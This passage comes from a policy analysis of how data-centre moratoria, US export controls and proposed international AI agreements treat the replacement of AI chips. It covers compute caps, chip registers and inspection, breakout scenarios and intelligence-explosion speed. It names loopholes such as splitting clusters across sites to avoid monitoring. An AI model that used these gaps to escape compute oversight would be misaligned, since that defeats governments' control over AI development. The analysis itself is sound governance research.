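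Replacing chips does not in itself require an environmental permit, but related work might. For example, the owner might need an air permit to add backup generators.

The state legislature had already passed its own one-year moratorium on 4 June, by 44 votes to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly (Best Law Firms, *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*). The New York State Senate text applies to data centres of 20 megawatts or more and exempts the modification or renewal of permits already issued by the environment department. An owner could therefore still have an existing permit changed to accommodate new equipment. The bill was awaiting Hochul's decision in early September (Hughes, 2026, *Curbs on data centers top list of bills awaiting Hochul*). The Rockland County Business Journal expected a veto (*Governor Hochul Signs Executive Order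 Imposing One-Year Moratorium on Large Data Centers*, 2026).

The bill would require existing data centres to meet new energy-efficiency goals within two years, according to National Law Review's *New York Legislature Passes Data Center Moratorium; Bill Awaits Governor’s Approval*. State agencies would set those goals later and would consider the reuse of waste heat. If they measured efficiency by the computing done per unit of electricity, many owners would find it easiest to comply by replacing old chips early.

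In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott paused new grid connections for data centres on 3 August while state bodies carry out an audit, McGuireWoods reports. Owners of sites that are already connected do not need a new connection to replace their chips.

### One 100-megawatt site under each text

A working 100-megawatt site can run about 73,000 H100s. Replacing them with as many GB300s as the same power supply can run raises computing capacity by roughly 60%, as in the earlier example of a megawatt limit.

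A one-for-one exchange would bring the full 150%, but the owner would need 155 megawatts to run 73,000 GB300 chips. The table shows how each text would apply to a change to GB300s within the existing 100 megawatts and to an expansion to 155 megawatts.

| Text | Status | Newer chips within 100 MW | Expansion to 155 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium Act, U.S. Senate and U.S. House of Representatives | Both in committee | Probably barred | Barred |
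| City of Savannah | Adopted August 2026, temporary | Allowed | Unclear |
| New York, Executive Order 62 | Signed July 2026, temporary | Allowed | Frozen if it needs a new discretionary state permit |
| New York State Senate bill | Passed, unsigned in early September 2026 | Allowed | Allowed if a change to existing permits is enough |
| City of Paris, Texas | Adoption unconfirmed | Allowed if outside impacts do not rise | May need review |
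| City of Harmony | Draft | Allowed | Needs a conditional use permit |

Savannah's rule is unclear on expansion because its drafters seem not to have considered a site this large. The freeze covers the expansion of an existing facility "to" large-scale capacity, meaning 10 megawatts, and a 100-megawatt site is already above that threshold. Read literally, the ordinance would let the site's owner apply to add another 55 megawatts, while a competitor with 9 megawatts could not add one. The wording favours the owner, though the city would surely object and could cite the harms that the ordinance is meant to prevent.

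"Allowed" in the table also assumes that the owner can get any ordinary permits for the work. Switching to GB300s may require new pipes, pumps and wiring, and some freezes could block that work without mentioning chips. Lexington, Kentucky, has paused "permits, development plans, and zone changes" related to data centres until 31 October 2027, according to the City of Lexington's *Data Centers in Lexington* (2026). Under wording that broad, an owner who needed a plumbing permit might have to wait a year, while an owner whose halls already had liquid cooling could install new racks at once.

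The moratorium in Warner Robins, Georgia, is narrower and covers applications for "constructing, establishing or expanding" a data centre, according to Houston Home Journal's *Warner Robins Council approves data center moratorium for six months*. It therefore probably doesn't cover work inside an existing hall.

A freeze can also affect existing data centres differently depending on their size. Oklahoma City adopted a moratorium on new data centres on 21 April 2026 and a few weeks later voted seven to two to exempt existing ones with loads of 75 megawatts or less, according to OK Energy Today's *Oklahoma City offers data center exemptions* (2026). If upgrading a hall needed a city approval that the moratorium covered, the owner of a 100-megawatt site could not go ahead, while a competitor within the 75-megawatt limit could.

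Most of these local rules would let the owner add 60% more computing capacity because they aren't meant to limit computing. Savannah's ordinance cites water use, strain on the electricity grid, noise, waste heat, diesel fumes, lorry traffic and the loss of industrial buildings. Faster chips need not make any of these worse if the site's power and cooling stay the same.

Local moratoria restrict new sites far more than they restrict computing. This matters when they are counted as limits on AI, though it would be unfair to call it a loophole in a zoning rule. A city that wanted to stop chip upgrades would need a different justification from the ones it now gives, because the effects of a more capable AI model do not fall on the neighbours of the building where it runs.

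### Projects already under way

A freeze also has to deal with data centres that have permits or foundations but no chips yet. Under the Moratorium Act, construction may not "commence or proceed", so work would stop on the day the law took effect, even at fully permitted sites. The bill's definition of a data centre includes server racks, so an owner with a finished but empty hall probably could not install racks already in storage. This makes the bill unusually effective against planned expansion, but it would also impose heavy losses on companies that had broken no rule.

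Local governments have generally been more lenient. Savannah lets a project continue if its owner had a valid building permit before the moratorium began and had already spent substantial sums in good-faith reliance on it. The spending must be material compared with the project's total cost, and it can include site preparation, foundations, utilities and materials made specially for the facility. The owner must file a claim within 30 days or lose the right. Buying standard AI chips would be weak evidence for such a claim, since the owner could use them elsewhere.

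Savannah requires less for an occupied warehouse, where a binding contract for the conversion, together with substantial spending, can replace the permit.

The New York legislature chose a simpler test, exempting projects that have begun construction by the date the law takes effect. This gives developers a reason to start construction as soon as a bill looks likely to pass. The test is also open to dispute. The Business Council of New York State, the state's main business lobby, called the scope of the moratorium "very unclear" in *S.10642 (Gonzalez)/A .11560 (Rules/Barrett)*.

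Hochul's order is harder on applicants because it covers applications that the environment department had received but not yet judged complete. Davis Wright Tremaine considers it an open question whether developers who have already invested heavily have a legal right to continue.

Other cities have named the project they want to exempt. Tulsa's council approved a moratorium until 31 December that exempts the first two phases of Project Anthem, the only major data-centre project in the county's pipeline, according to KRMG's *Tulsa City Council votes to approve moratorium on data center construction*. The mayor had not yet decided whether to sign it. With that exemption, the moratorium would let Project Anthem begin while blocking projects that nobody had formally proposed.

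Exemptions of this sort can decide whether a freeze becomes law. Maine's legislature approved a statewide moratorium in the spring of 2026, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it on 24 April, citing the lack of a suitable exemption for a $550 million redevelopment in Jay. The legislature failed to override the veto, McGuireWoods reports.

An exemption for permitted projects allows computing capacity to grow by more than power capacity, because the permit covers a building and its power supply, not a particular chip. A company could get a permit for a 100-megawatt hall in 2026, open it in 2029 and fill it with 2029 chips. If energy efficiency keeps improving by 40% a year, the rate Epoch AI found, the hall would supply about 2.7 times as much computing as it would have with the chips on sale in 2026.

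## Export rules on AI chips

US export rules regulate AI chips, whereas state and local freezes regulate buildings and mostly don't cover the chips inside them. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which chips may leave the country and on what terms. Its rules include a replacement clause far more exact than any in the moratorium bills, and since 2025 they have also limited quantities. Most of those limits count shipments, so a replacement chip can use up part of the buyer's allowance.

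### Limits on shipments and limits on stock

A stock limit applies to the chips an owner has at a given moment, so retiring one makes room for another. A shipment limit applies to deliveries, so a replacement uses up quota just as an additional chip would, and retiring the old chip doesn't restore any.

Suppose a country has no AI chips and may import 25,000 H100-equivalents a year. If its owners run every chip for four years, their stock stops growing at 100,000, because each year's imports then only make up for retirements. If they run every chip for eight years, it stops at 200,000. In general,

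stock = annual quota × service life

so owners can double their capacity just by keeping chips twice as long. A limit on the number of installed chips, by contrast, rewards early retirement.

Some shipment limits count everything delivered since a starting date and never reset. Once the buyer has used up the quota, each failed chip is a permanent loss, so the limit works like a cap that forbids replacement.

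Shipment limits are easier to check than stock limits, because an exporter's sales records show what it delivered, while checking a stock limit requires someone to find out what is running inside the data centre. But a shipment limit does not cover chips that the importing country makes itself.

### License Exception RPL

An exporter of a controlled item normally needs a licence from BIS. A licence exception removes that need in defined circumstances, and the one for repairs is License Exception RPL, section 740.10 of the Export Administration Regulations. eCFR's *License Exception Servicing and replacement of parts and equipment (RPL)*, the government's online version of that section as of August 2026, sets separate conditions for parts and for whole units.

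An exporter may send a part only for the immediate repair of equipment that left the United States lawfully, and only one new part for each old one. The old part, which may be defective or just worn, must be destroyed abroad or promptly returned to the supplier. The new part may not improve the equipment's basic characteristics, such as its "accuracy, capability, performance or productivity". A circuit board with components mounted on it counts as a part, but a major subsystem made up of several such assemblies does not. A board carrying one AI chip should therefore qualify, while a tray that holds several is harder to classify.

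The conditions are tighter for whole units. The unit must be defective or otherwise unusable, for example because the supplier sent the wrong item, and equipment "worn out from normal use" does not qualify. The ban on improvement also applies. If the unit is in China, the supplier may charge only for transport and labour, and must ensure that the old unit is destroyed or returned before the new one ships or promptly afterwards. For some other countries, the supplier must also act within 12 months or the warranty period, whichever is shorter, but that deadline does not apply to China.

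An owner therefore cannot use RPL to replace a worn-out server, but can use it to replace the worn boards inside one at a time. That could keep the server running for many years without making it any faster.

Under RPL, k in the formula for one-for-one replacement, r(k − 1), cannot exceed 1, so capacity does not grow however many chips the owner replaces. The old unit must be disposed of, so it cannot keep running elsewhere. Exporters also may not send spares abroad to stockpile for future use, but they may top up a set of spares that BIS authorised with the original equipment.

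These conditions also remove most of the motive to falsely report a failure, since the owner would give up a working chip and receive an equal one. An owner could still gain by claiming to have destroyed the old chip and keeping it. The text could guard against this better. It requires exporters to keep a certificate of destruction or return for explosives detectors and certain military items, but not for AI chips.

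The ban on improvement covers more than a TPP limit would. An H200 has the same TPP as an H100, but its better memory would probably count as an improvement in performance or productivity. The text gives no figures, so a supplier has to judge for itself how small a difference is acceptable. If the manufacturer has discontinued the old model and only faster chips are on sale, the supplier has to apply for a licence.

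### How far RPL reaches AI chips

BIS has closed most licence exceptions to AI chips bound for China and a number of other countries, or for companies anywhere that are headquartered in China. In July 2026, according to eCFR's *Restrictions on all License Exceptions*, a short list of exceptions, including RPL, remained open for AI chips and the servers that contain them. The November 2026 rule then amended this part of the regulations. The law firm Holland & Knight, in *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), names two licence exceptions that the rule removed, and neither is RPL.

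If destination were the only issue, a US supplier could replace a defective H200 in China with another H200 without a new licence. It could not send a whole unit to a country that the United States designates as a supporter of terrorism, or send parts there for equipment controlled on national security grounds. For Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Syria, Russia and Belarus, it could use only exceptions that the sanctions rules expressly allow.

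Other conditions can exclude a particular chip. A smuggled chip never qualifies, because its original export was unlawful. BIS can make it a condition of a licence that later replacement parts need their own licences, and it can suspend the exception without notice. For whole units, the original export must have had a licence or other authorisation. This may exclude chips that companies sold to China before the controls began in October 2022, when those exports needed neither.

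A more serious doubt is whether RPL lifts controls on who will use an item and for what. According to BIS's *Part 740*, licence exceptions lift requirements that arise under four of the regulations' general prohibitions, but these controls fall under a different one. One such control, as Holland & Knight describe it, requires a licence for AI hardware exported "for an entity" with headquarters in China. Read strictly, this could block the replacement of a Chinese company's defective chip even where the destination rules allow it.

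One can reasonably argue the opposite, because the list that keeps RPL available expressly covers shipments to companies headquartered in China, wherever those companies are located, and it would have little purpose if another rule always blocked those shipments. A careful supplier would ask BIS before shipping.

### Country allocations in the AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025, came closest to a worldwide cap on AI chips. It left the United States and 18 allies and partners almost unrestricted, kept advanced chips from China and other countries under a US arms embargo, and limited the supply to all other countries. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) describes this limit as a cumulative cap on each country's total processing performance, which applied to operators without special approval.

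The cap applied to exports. BIS would normally have approved licences in the order importers applied, until a country reached its allocation. A company replacing old hardware would have competed for the same quota as one building its first data centre. The only possible exemption was for replacements of defective chips, since a supplier using the RPL licence exception would not have needed a licence.

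Small buyers had a separate allowance. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), each recipient could import up to 26.9 million TPP in a calendar year without a licence, or about 1,700 H100s. A recipient that used the full allowance each year and kept its chips would have the equivalent of 6,800 H100s after four years and 13,600 after eight. Because the allowance was set in TPP, it covered fewer chips if they were newer, such as about 670 GB300s a year.

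Operators with special approval faced different limits. A company from a rationed country could get approval to build up to a specified scale, which Hughes Hubbard & Reed calculate could give it more than six times the TPP otherwise available to its whole country. They describe the approval as a way to increase a company's "cumulative installed base", which leaves the treatment of replacement chips unclear. "Installed base" suggests the chips in place today, so that retiring some would make room for others, but "cumulative" suggests a running total that retirements do not reduce.

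American and allied operators with a broader approval had to keep at least 75% of their controlled chips in the United States and partner countries, and could put no more than 7% in any one country elsewhere. Because these limits were shares of the operator's current stock, replacing chips could put it in breach. Suppose an operator had 75,000 chips in the United States and partner countries and 25,000 elsewhere. If it retired 5,000 of the 75,000 before their replacements arrived, that group's share would fall to 73.7%, and the operator would be in breach without sending any more chips abroad. Drafters who set limits as shares of a stock need to allow for such gaps.

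None of this took effect in practice. Companies were to comply from 15 May 2025, but BIS announced that month that it would not enforce the rule, as Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* reported. The formal repeal came on 19 November 2026.

### H200s for China

In January 2026 the Trump administration eased the rules on selling some advanced chips to China. Under the rule published in the Federal Register (2026), BIS considers each application on its merits instead of normally refusing it. To qualify for this review, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, and must already have been on sale in the United States when the rule appeared. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X meet these conditions.

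Under the quantity limit, the combined total processing performance (TPP) of all units of a chip exported to China and Macau may not exceed half that of the units US customers have received for domestic use since the chip's launch. Because every unit of the same chip has the same TPP, this allows at most one chip to be exported to China and Macau for every two delivered for use in the United States.

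This is a cumulative limit on shipments, and the rule does not address retired or replaced chips. A Chinese company that scraps an H200 gets no quota back, and the Chinese quota does not shrink if an American company scraps one. Even free replacements under RPL probably count toward the limit, because it refers to what has been "exported to China or Macau" and makes no exception for repairs.

The quota can grow only while US customers keep buying the same model. If they had received 600,000 H200s by the time they switched to newer chips, the limit for China would stay at 300,000 permanently. Once Chinese buyers had used the whole quota, they could obtain no more H200s under this policy. At the failure rate that Zeoli found for H100s, about 288,000 would still work five years later.

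The January rule contains several requirements that would be useful in a replacement clause. The applicant must report a chip's processing performance, memory bandwidth, memory capacity, connection speed to other chips and peak power, which together describe the chip much better than TPP alone. The applicant must also explain any change in a model's specifications since launch, so a manufacturer could not quietly improve a chip and keep selling it under the old name. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment against the stated performance.

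US officials have also reportedly considered limiting each Chinese buyer to 75,000 chips. The January rule contains no such limit. The number means little until someone decides what it counts:

- If it covers all deliveries ever made, a buyer that reached the limit would have about 72,000 working chips five years later, at Zeoli's failure rate.
- If it covers deliveries in a year, the buyer's stock could reach 300,000 with a four-year service life.
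- If it covers the chips a buyer has at one time, the stock stays at 75,000, and the buyer can exchange old chips for better ones as far as US licences allow.

A limit per buyer also needs a rule on affiliated companies, like the one in Savannah's moratorium. Otherwise, a corporate group could multiply its quota by ordering through subsidiaries.

### Overseas data centres

Chinese companies can also rent computing capacity in other countries. The BIS rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, restricts this. Exporters need a licence to send AI chips to any data centre abroad if they know it provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters or a parent company in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates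 12 million TPP to about 750 H100s or H200s.

The threshold applies to the capacity available to the restricted companies, not to shipments or an operator's total stock, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains. A data centre with 100,000 chips can stay below it by renting only 700 H100s to Chinese customers. Capacity at separate sites counts together if the operator runs them as one system.

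This treats replacements much as a stock limit does. An operator that rents 750 H100s to Chinese companies can move those companies to 300 GB300s, which total exactly 12 million TPP. With 750 GB300s, the total would be 30 million and the supplier would need a licence. Replacing the H100s with H200s would leave the total unchanged.

The rule also covers the reuse of older chips. When an American customer moves to newer hardware, the operator may want to rent the older chips to a Chinese company. BIS treats a change from a permitted use to a restricted one as a transfer that needs a licence. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), this holds even if the operator had no part in the original export. The operator therefore needs a licence to provide the older chips to restricted customers beyond the threshold.

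The same rule requires licences for AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts American companies that report their shipments. The requirement sets no limit on quantity. Because it depends on destination, RPL should still allow a supplier to replace a defective chip in these countries with an equivalent one.

| Limit | Status in December 2026 | What it counts | Unit | Effect of a replacement |
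|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Rule, country allocations | Repealed, never enforced | Shipments, cumulative | TPP | Uses quota |
| Diffusion Rule, small buyers | Repealed, never enforced | Shipments per year | TPP | Uses quota |
| Diffusion Rule, location of approved operators' chips | Repealed, never enforced | Stock | Share of chips | None if the old and new chips are in the same place and overlap |
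| H200-class chips for China | In force since January 2026 | Shipments since the chip's launch | TPP, relative to US sales | Uses quota |
| 75,000 chips per Chinese buyer | Reported idea | Undecided | Chips | Depends on what it counts |
| Overseas data centres | In force since November 2026 | Capacity available to restricted companies | TPP | Free if total TPP stays within the threshold |

The November rule may still change. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, and WilmerHale questions whether the agency has the legal power to regulate rented computing. BIS used to advise that providing this service fell outside the export rules, and a bill to extend its authority has not become law.

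Data centres that already exceeded the threshold when the rule appeared have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to keep serving the same customers. Under the rule, those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". Such an operator would keep its existing chips, but might be unable to replace a failed chip even with an identical one, since the restriction depends on the chip's use and RPL may not lift it. Failures alone would shrink its stock very slowly. It would lose more by being cut off from newer chips, which its competitors could continue to install.

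## Proposed international agreements on chips and data centres

US export rules do not limit the chips that American companies install at home or the chips that China makes for itself, but an international agreement could cover both. Researchers and commentators published several designs for one in 2025 and 2026, and they disagree on whether the world's stock of AI chips should grow, stay the same size or shrink. They have written very little about replacement, which takes up half a sentence in the most detailed legal text.

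### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft

That text comes from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and believe that superintelligence, meaning AI much better than people at every mental task, would probably lead to human extinction if anyone built it with today's methods. Under their draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition of states that bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and puts almost all AI chips under inspection to enforce the ban.

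Owners may keep clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents without monitoring. Any larger set of chips must be housed in a data centre that the government has declared to the coalition's technical body. Governments have 120 days to find these larger clusters and move them. They must then update a register every 90 days, listing the type and quantity of the chips and, where possible, their serial numbers. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals.

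The draft sets no limit on the number of chips at declared sites. An owner may replace H100s with the fastest chips on sale, or keep the H100s and install the new chips beside them. The technical body must approve each transfer, but the draft presumes approval for sales within and between member states. Scher and colleagues reason that AI chips last only a few years, so a sale has a fairly short-term effect. Chipmaking equipment could produce chips for much longer, so the United States and China would both have to agree to each sale of it. But cloud companies have kept some chips for eight or nine years, so a country that stocked up before leaving the agreement could benefit for longer than Scher and colleagues assume.

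The rules on retired chips are much stricter. A broken or surplus chip counts as a working one until the technical body certifies its destruction, and nobody may salvage or resell its parts without permission. But the draft does not require owners to destroy a working chip when its replacement arrives. A company that bought 100,000 GB300 chips to replace 100,000 H100s could run both sets at declared sites, which would give it 3.5 times its original capacity.

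The draft is also meant to stop chips from improving. It lists the design of faster or more efficient AI chips, and advances in making them, as restricted research, which the technical body would either prohibit or monitor. The concern is that more efficient chips would make a hidden data centre harder to detect, because it would draw less power for the same work.

A prohibition would limit how much computing power owners could gain by replacing their chips. An owner of H100s could still move to Rubin chips, which do four times as many 16-bit operations a second, but every later replacement would only match the chip it replaced. The prohibition would also help owners who want an identical replacement, because manufacturers would have no newer model to switch to. It would disadvantage all users of AI chips, including the medical and scientific users whose work the draft is meant to protect.

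### Renewing a 16-chip cluster

The draft caps both the speed and the memory of unmonitored clusters. A set of chips exceeds the cap if it can perform more than 15,824 trillion 16-bit operations a second or has more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, which are the totals for 16 H100s. The table shows how many newer chips an owner could have without exceeding either limit.

| Chip | Allowed by speed | Allowed by memory | Largest unmonitored cluster | Its speed in H100-equivalents |
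|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| H200 | 16 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| GB200 chip | 6 | 6 | 6 | 15 |
| GB300 chip | 6 | 4 | 4 | 10 |

An owner who replaced 16 H100s with 16 GB300 chips would have the speed of 40 H100s and three and a half times the permitted memory, and would have to move the cluster to a declared site. A rule that only counted chips would have let the owner keep it unmonitored. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s would need two years to complete the largest training run the draft permits. Sixteen GB300 chips would need less than ten months.

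The memory limit restricts switching from H100s to H200s, which a cap on TPP does not. It also makes replacing old chips with newer ones less attractive. Replacing 16 H100s with four GB300s would reduce the cluster's speed by more than a third, so most owners would do better to keep their H100s until the chips failed.

The definition is less clear for chips that are especially fast at 8-bit arithmetic. It equates one H100 with either 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second or a TPP of 15,824, and it does not specify which number format to use for the TPP of a newer chip. On speed alone, an owner could keep three Rubin chips if inspectors counted 16-bit operations, but only one if they used TPP at 8 bits.

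Chips in the same building count together even if no cable connects them, so the owner of a full cluster must remove old chips before bringing in new ones. A failed chip still counts until the technical body has certified its destruction. Until then, an owner with one failed H100 has only 15 working chips.

The weak point is that sixteen working H100s, once removed, could form a second cluster under the limit in another building. The draft requires 14 days' notice before a transfer and forbids moving small clusters between sites to defeat monitoring. But it does not require registration of every loose chip, on the expectation that few will remain outside declared sites. An owner with two addresses could therefore double the unmonitored capacity with little risk of discovery.

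### A production limit meant for replacement

The draft covers replacement in half a sentence about chip factories. The coalition's Executive Council may limit the world's annual output of AI chips. These limits should "allow replacement of aging chips and modest expansion" and prevent stockpiles that would shorten the time a country needs to build superintelligence after it withdraws.

Like a limit on shipments, a limit on output can sustain a stock equal to annual output multiplied by service life. In January 2026 Epoch AI counted more than 15 million H100-equivalents worldwide, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). If chips lasted five years, factories would have to make 3 million H100-equivalents a year to hold the stock at that level. At that output, the stock would grow to 24 million if owners kept their chips for eight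 years.

The council would also have to decide what "aging" means. If it counted only failures, at the 0.82% a year that Zeoli found for H100s, factories would need to make 123,000 H100-equivalents a year, about one twenty-fourth as many. The draft also does not specify whether the limit would apply to the number of chips or their capacity. Three million Rubin chips have the 16-bit speed of 12 million H100s, so a limit on the number of chips could let computing capacity grow rapidly through replacement.

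A limit on world output also does not determine who gets the chips. Since the draft presumes approval for sales, one country could buy most of a year's production and expand its stock, while others could not buy enough to replace chips that fail.

The council may never adopt a production limit, because it can do so only by consensus, and either of its initial members, the United States and China, could block it. The head of the technical body can lower the 16-chip threshold for 30 days in an emergency, but has no such power over production.

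A large country could therefore prepare to expand while complying with the draft. It could buy chips every year, install them at declared sites and use them for permitted services until it withdrew. Other members would see the build-up in the register and could object, but no article would require the country to stop.

Scher and colleagues respond to the objection that existing chips would let a country break out of the agreement too quickly. They write that if governments dismantled both the chips and the factories, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They would still keep the chips so that people can go on using today's AI, and they are optimistic that good verification and a firm will to enforce the agreement would stop a rogue state. That answer is less convincing for the United States and China, which would have the most chips and would be the hardest countries to enforce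 the agreement against.

### AI 2040: Plan A

*AI 2040*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, is a year-by-year scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Its authors call the plan a recommendation, not a prediction, and put the chance that something like it happens at 5–20%, according to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of a podcast interview about it.

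In the plan's first step, the two governments take joint control of new chip production, find existing chips and move them to data centres that each side can audit. Scott Alexander, who contributed to the scenario, reports an estimate in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) that the governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips. In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, also on Astral Codex Ten, he adds that buyers of AI chips would have to register and would need further permission to resell them. A company therefore could not quietly pass on its old chips when it bought new ones.

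In Plan A, total computing capacity rises about fivefold a year until 2033, then by between 26% and 100% a year until 2040, according to figures that Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* takes from one of the scenario's supplements. Recent growth has been threefold a year. The middle of the later range is 58% a year, slightly less than the 62% that a one-for-one rule would allow if Nvidia's chips kept improving at their past rate. From 2034, governments could therefore freeze the number of chips, let owners replace the oldest quarter every year and still get roughly the growth the plan calls for.

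The AI Futures Project wants AI to improve mainly through more hardware because governments can track chips and, if necessary, destroy them. Better algorithms are easier to copy and could reach a hidden project. More hardware also lets developers use large models that reason in readable text, which people can check more easily than the internal signals of a smaller, more efficient model.

Alexander's further reason for continuing to build is that a standstill would not last. The New START treaty on nuclear weapons lasted for years before Russia and the United States fell out over Ukraine, and the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. He concludes that governments should use the time an agreement gives them to make AI safe, with the help of more capable AI systems.

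The scenario does contain some caps on stock, which limit the capacity AI services may use under different privacy rules. The critical essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* lists these caps as 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide for services that keep none of their users' data, 100 million for services with a weaker guarantee, and 100 billion for services with no such guarantee. Because the caps are measured in capacity, an operator under the smallest one would have to give up about 2.5 H100s for each GB300 chip it installed. The largest cap is more than 6,000 times the world's stock in January 2026, so it would not restrict replacement for years.

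The essay's main objection is that Plan A has no procedure for settling disputes between governments. In the scenario, when the US president and Xi Jinping disagree over a dangerous training method, they bargain and threaten each other until one gives way. A dispute over how fast a country may replace its chips would presumably end the same way. One of the scenario's authors replied that even this would be better than today's situation and invited proposals for a better procedure.

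### Growth as a danger if the deal fails

Plan A's growth in hardware could make the collapse of the deal far more dangerous. Forethought compares the extra chips to dry tinder for an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems speed up AI research and so produce better AI systems, which speed it up further. It cites AI Futures Project's estimate that ten times as much computing capacity makes this process about five times as fast. Under Plan A, capacity would grow about 100-fold by 2033, making the explosion 25 times as fast, and about 10,000-fold by 2040, making it some 600 times as fast. Progress that would once have taken a year might then take less than a day.

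Plan A relies on the threat that if either the United States or China breaks the deal, the other can destroy its computing capacity. Plan A calls this mutually assured compute destruction. The United States would put almost all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would put its own in Canada. The chips would also stop working unless the other side kept sending them an encrypted signal.

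Forethought doubts that a government would carry out the threat. The government would have to detect the violation and respond very quickly, because even a few days' delay could let the intelligence explosion finish first. It would have to destroy the cheating country's factories and robots as well as its data centres, since that country could otherwise rebuild quickly. It would also know that its rival would probably destroy its own data centres in return. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that such exposed sites could also invite a first strike, because each side would fear losing its data centres in a false alarm. Friedman adds that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations instead of countries with interests of their own.

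Each country keeps some old chips in "cold storage", beyond the reach of the other's threat, in amounts that match its capacity before the deal. The United States holds 80% of this reserve and China 8%. The reserve is tiny compared with the 2040 stock, but it would be most of what remained if both sides destroyed each other's data centres. China would then have a tenth of the American capacity, down from more than half before the destruction. A replacement clause that counts storage as retirement needs to account for such reserves, because stored chips can come back into use.

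Under Plan A, a country can prepare for breakout by taking part, because the agreement supplies the chips, power and buildings. It would still have to defeat the monitoring and survive the threat of destruction. The authors expect the deal to be fragile. In a comment under *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, one of them gives it about a 50% chance of dissolving or becoming much weaker by 2040.

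Forethought leans towards the opposite plan, which would ban the construction of new computing capacity and chip factories but let AI improve slowly through software. Governments could allow more hardware later if needed, but would find it very hard to destroy data centres that people had come to depend on. The main drawback is that better software could leak to hidden projects, and the resulting models might be harder to oversee.

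The proposal does not say whether owners could replace their chips during the ban, which could decide whether the ban works. Suppose the number of chips stays fixed and owners replace the oldest quarter every year. If chips improve by 36% a year, capacity rises about 22-fold in ten years. If they improve by 62% a year, it rises about 124-fold. By AI Futures Project's estimate, an intelligence explosion would then be roughly 9 times as fast in the first case and 29 times as fast in the second. The higher figure slightly exceeds the 25-fold speed-up that Forethought fears from Plan A in 2033. Chips might improve more slowly if manufacturers could sell only replacements, but a ban on expansion would still need to limit the capacity of replacement chips to keep the danger from building up again.

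### Restricting the supply of chips

Some readers of the scenario wanted governments to restrict hardware much more tightly. In the online discussion with AI Futures Project, one commenter described a "Plan A*" in which algorithms would keep improving but governments would heavily restrict the supply of computing capacity. The commenter thought this alone could delay superintelligence by 15 to 30 years in many circumstances.

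The comment doesn't specify the size of the restriction or a rule on replacement. Only a very deep cut in supply would stop growth. The stock of chips now triples each year, so even after a 90% cut in deliveries, new chips each year would equal a fifth of the existing stock. Capacity would hold steady if owners retired their chips after five years and would eventually double if they kept them for ten. A company could also stock up before the restriction and then use its yearly supply to expand rather than to replace old chips.

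Another commenter proposed dismantling the chip supply chain. Governments would destroy a large share of existing chips, the factories and the machines that print the finest circuits, and would disperse the engineers who know how to build them. The commenter estimated that rebuilding would take 10 to 20 years, which would leave time to revive a failed agreement. The commenter also trusted governments more to control physical objects than to judge which algorithms were dangerous.

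Destroying chip factories would make replacement impossible except from existing spares. The commenter believed that most chips break after about five years of use, so a hidden project would soon run short. But at the failure rate Zeoli found in working clusters, about 92% of H100s would still work after ten years, though the rate could rise with age. The plan would therefore depend on destroying existing chips as well as factories.

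AI Futures Project replied that dismantling the supply chain might be as good as Plan A or better. But it worried that a hidden project with 100,000 chips, which would have little advantage in a world full of AI data centres, might have a large one in a world without them. The commenter answered that spies would probably discover such a project, and that governments that had just destroyed their own factories would be willing to bomb it.

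### Consumer hardware and tradable permits

Plan A does not restrict phones, laptops and games consoles at first. According to Alexander, it estimates that training one frontier model would require linking 5–10% of the world's phones and computers, and that nobody could do this secretly. The danger would grow if people owned many more devices or much faster ones.

The proposal includes two suggested remedies in case consumer hardware approaches about twice its present level, which it would reach in the mid-2030s at current growth rates. Manufacturers could redesign consumer chips so that they cannot train AI, and governments would then set no limit on them. For chips without the redesign, governments could issue a fixed number of permits that companies could buy and sell, a system called cap-and-trade. Alexander expects buyers to notice cap-and-trade mainly as a tax.

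The suggestion does not specify what a permit would cover. Most people who buy a phone are replacing an old one, so the choice matters a good deal:

- If each new device needs a permit, replacements use up permits just as additional devices do. Owners would keep their old phones for longer.
- If a permit covers one device in use, a person who hands in an old phone can pass its permit to the new one. Total capacity then rises as phones improve.
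- If a permit covers a fixed amount of computing capacity, the buyer of a phone twice as fast needs one more permit of the same size. This would hold total capacity steady, but officials would have to know when people had stopped using their old phones.

A seller could prepare for any of these systems by filling warehouses before it began, unless governments also counted unsold devices.

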